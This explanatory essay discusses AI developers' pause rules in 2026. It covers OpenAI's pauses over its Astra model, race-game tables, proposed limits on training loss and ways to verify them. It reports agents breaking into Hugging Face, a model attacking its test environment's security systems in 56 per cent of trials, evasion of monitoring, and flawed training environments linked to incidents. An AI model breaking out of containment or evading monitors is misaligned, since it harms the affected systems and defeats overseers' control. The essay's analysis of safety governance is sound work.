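Weak tests give more inconclusive results, which allow a developer in a hurry to continue under the first rule but not under the second. The second rule therefore gives that developer a good reason to pay for better tests.

Under the second rule, developers may be tempted instead to read an inconclusive test as a clear one. If the cautious developer treated just one inconclusive test in ten as ruling out danger, the expected result would fall from 3.4 to slightly below zero.

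### The rules in developers' frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has set out capability levels since December 2023. The framework committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level until it had worked out further protections, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

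According to Fortune, OpenAI committed to pause once a model had reached the level, which means stopping on evidence of danger. In practice, OpenAI began to act when it could not rule out that a model had reached it.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework set alert thresholds below its critical capability levels so that a response could begin before a model reached one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the stricter rule. Signatories commit to continuing with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error, but they write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves.

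Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its chief executive, Amodei, has since described a looser rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Under this rule, Anthropic keeps building unless evidence of danger convinces it to stop.

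### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI first stopped work immediately after an accident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

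A test result led to the next stop. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model, Astra. It had rated earlier models no higher than High, the level below. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. Evaluations continued under the new rules.

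On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring. It was also holding back its largest planned run, and trained smaller models first to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Four days later it announced that Astra met the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on one benchmark, so that test could no longer measure the model's limits. In harder tests led by experts, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

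OpenAI slowed down while it was unsure whether Astra was dangerous, and sped up again around the time it became sure that Astra was. These decisions are consistent if OpenAI paused to build safeguards, because by the time it resumed, it thought they were strong enough. But the case for resuming depended entirely on those safeguards, since no test had shown that Astra was less capable than OpenAI feared.

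Two results supported that case. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used the hardest tasks from the test behind the July accident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did.

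The second result is impressive, but the test resembles an accident that OpenAI already knew about, and a model that recognised the trap would also have passed. The first result means that protection depends heavily on other safeguards. If an attacker had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success at each attempt, they would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI's other safeguards include filters, monitoring and limits on who can use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

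OpenAI also adopted the stricter rule for individual runs. When its monitors raise a top-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, by contrast, staff had let a test continue after an alert. A mistaken pause does much less harm than mistakenly holding back a whole generation of models, because it delays only one run and staff can reverse it.

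OpenAI said the August measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone requires about 20 per cent as much computation as the work it monitors. A significant number of Astra's research tasks were still on hold on 18 August, and some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold in September.

If delay removes a tenth of a project's value each year, a two-week pause removes only about 0.4 per cent. In the earlier example, with a 5 per cent chance that scaling was dangerous, a two-week pause would be worthwhile if it had even a 1 in 270 chance of revealing whether it was. This calculation leaves out what rivals do during the pause.

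OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models again in September. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, wrote in November that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that they named no outside body that had checked the pause. OpenAI later resumed the work and released Astra.

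### What one developer's stop achieves

A developer that stops prevents accidents in its own tests and training, whatever its rivals do. That was enough to justify the August pause, because OpenAI had just learned that its containment was weak.

A developer that stops on its own does much less to reduce a danger if rivals are approaching it too. If they are three months behind, they reach the same level three months later, so the leader's stop delays the danger by at most three months. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped to put safety measures in place while others carried on.

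Suppose a careful developer's system has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous and a careless rival's has an 8 per cent chance. Only the first system finished matters, and each developer is equally likely to finish first. The overall danger is then 5 per cent if both compete and 8 per cent if the careful developer drops out. But competition may make both less careful. If it raised their figures to 5 and 12 per cent, the overall danger would be 8.5 per cent, and the careful developer could lower it to 8 per cent by stopping.

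In its defence, Anthropic argues that careful companies also pull others towards better practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and says that rivals take more interest in a safety practice when job candidates mention it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He thinks even the best practice in this race is far from adequate. Nobody has measured which influence is stronger.

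### Why a shared catastrophe need not slow a race

A simple model shows why rivals might not slow down on their own, even if a catastrophe would ruin all of them.

Two developers can each race or stop. A safe system is worth G, which they split if both race. If the method they are using is dangerous, which has probability p, then anyone who uses it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them L. When the rival is racing, the two choices are worth

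race: (1 − p)G/2 − pL

stop: −pL

The difference is (1 − p)G/2. The loss L cancels because the developer suffers the catastrophe whether or not it races. If its rival races, the developer therefore does better by racing too, however large L is.

The next table shows the expected result for one of the two developers, using the gain of 100 and loss of 1,000 from the earlier scaling example. If both wait one period, they lose a tenth of the value, learn whether the method is safe, and share the gain if it is.

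| Probability of danger | Both race | Only the rival races | Only this developer races | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5 | −10 | 89 | 44.6 |
| 2% | 29 | −20 | 78 | 44.1 |
| 5% | −2.5 | −50 | 45 | 42.8 |
| 10% | −55 | −100 | −10 | 40.5 |

In every row, both developers do better if both wait than if both race. But at 5 per cent or less, each does even better by racing while the other waits, so a promise to wait needs enforcement. At 10 per cent, neither would want to race alone and each races only for fear that the other will, so each needs only a reliable way to see that the other has stopped.

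The result depends on three assumptions. One is that the danger comes from the method developers share, so a second racer adds no risk. If each system instead had its own independent 5 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, then when the rival races, racing would be worth −52.4 and stopping −50. With a loss of 10,000, the figures would be −930 and −500, so a larger catastrophe would now be a strong reason to stop. Independent risk is a better fit for accidents caused by poor containment, while the original assumption fits a flaw in training methods that every company uses.

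The model also assumes that a developer that stops gets no share of the gain. A developer that expected to share in the benefits of a rival's safe system would have less reason to race.

Finally, the rival has so far been assumed not to react to what the developer does. Suppose instead that a public stop might persuade the rival to stop too, and that otherwise both would race. If the danger is 5 per cent, stopping first is then worthwhile when the rival is more than 51 per cent likely to follow. That threshold falls to 32 per cent if the danger is 10 per cent, and rises to 91 per cent if it is 1 per cent. A stop can also raise the rival's own estimate of the danger, if the rival believes that the developer gave up something valuable.

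In response to OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the sort of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which noted that neither company was stopping altogether. However, Anthropic paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks that year. It was dealing with accidents of its own, so the pause is weak evidence that it was following OpenAI.

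### Proposals to slow down together

In September, Amodei called for all the leading companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI has begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Second, he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the July accident, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet.

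He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers, but that spending another year or two on safety now could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not propose halting training.

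In his second essay, in November, Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation, including required risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He still thought a complete stop was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the first essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down. An industry-wide slowdown might well preserve Anthropic's lead, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

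On 22 November, Pachocki proposed common limits based on pretraining loss "and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning. This is a form of the stricter rule, because developers would stop without first finding evidence of danger.

Pachocki expects new, transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured after February 2026, and nearly three years at the earlier rate. A limit set in Pachocki's range could therefore take effect soon.

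### Problems with a limit on loss

Companies can't yet compare their loss figures. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 104. If the first divides it into 130 tokens and the second into 160, their average losses are 0.80 and 0.65, so a rule that stops training below 0.70 would stop only the second.

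OpenAI employees replied that this was not yet a detailed proposal and that dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would easily remove the difference. The companies also measure loss on different private collections of code, but *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

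Cheating is harder to prevent. Kaplan argues that developers could make the loss look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its measured loss is infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable.

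More subtly, a developer could mix 5 per cent random noise into every prediction. This would raise the loss by about 0.05, enough to hide four months of progress at the recent rate, and the developer could remove the noise afterwards. Auditors who could read the training code and data would probably catch this, but they would find it harder to judge an honest change in training methods that happened to raise the loss.

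Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would also have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores higher on Anthropic's capability index.

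In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss has risen about 52 per cent as fast as capability at the leading edge (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies, but if it does, progress that would take six months without a limit would take about a year with one. The delay could be shorter if companies moved all their effort into later stages of training.

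Besides loss, Kaplan would therefore track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Better methods would also pile up unused, and capabilities could jump if the limit ended or somebody stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues think the limit would still be worth having because it would gain time, regulators could lift it gradually, and most other ways of slowing down have the same problem. They would prefer to restrict the development of new methods too.

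In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman points out that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume after any pause. With Pachocki's milestone, developers would at least know when to stop waiting. But better monitoring would not show that the next system was below the threshold, so the decision to resume would rest on the same kind of evidence as it did with Astra.

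### Checking that rivals have stopped

How much checking an agreement needs depends on how dangerous the developers think the next step is. Suppose both agree to wait, and one secretly races. If the other finds out in time to catch up, both end up racing and splitting any gain. If not, the cheat gets what it would have got by racing alone. With the figures in the race table, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection is above these levels:

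| Probability of danger | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 2% | 69% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | none |

Developers who think the danger is small will therefore keep an agreement only under almost perfect inspection, which they also have the least reason to accept. If research persuaded them that the danger was closer to 5 per cent, an agreement would be much easier to keep. Fines would also help, since at 5 per cent a developer gains only about 2 units by cheating, even if nobody notices.

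Inspectors would have to detect cheating quickly, which companies have struggled to do even with their own systems, as the delays in discovering the 2026 accidents show. To enforce a limit on loss, inspectors would also have to see all large training runs, because a company could report an old model and keep a better one secret.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers some figures that inspectors could use on how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The computing figures would be the most useful for detecting a secret race, because a large training run needs a lot of computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures from inside the company. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors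 whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

An early attempt shows how much of the evidence may remain private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers move faster. METR could say that evidence had been removed and describe it in general terms. It also found that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways. A rival deciding whether to keep an agreement would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of the reasons for it.
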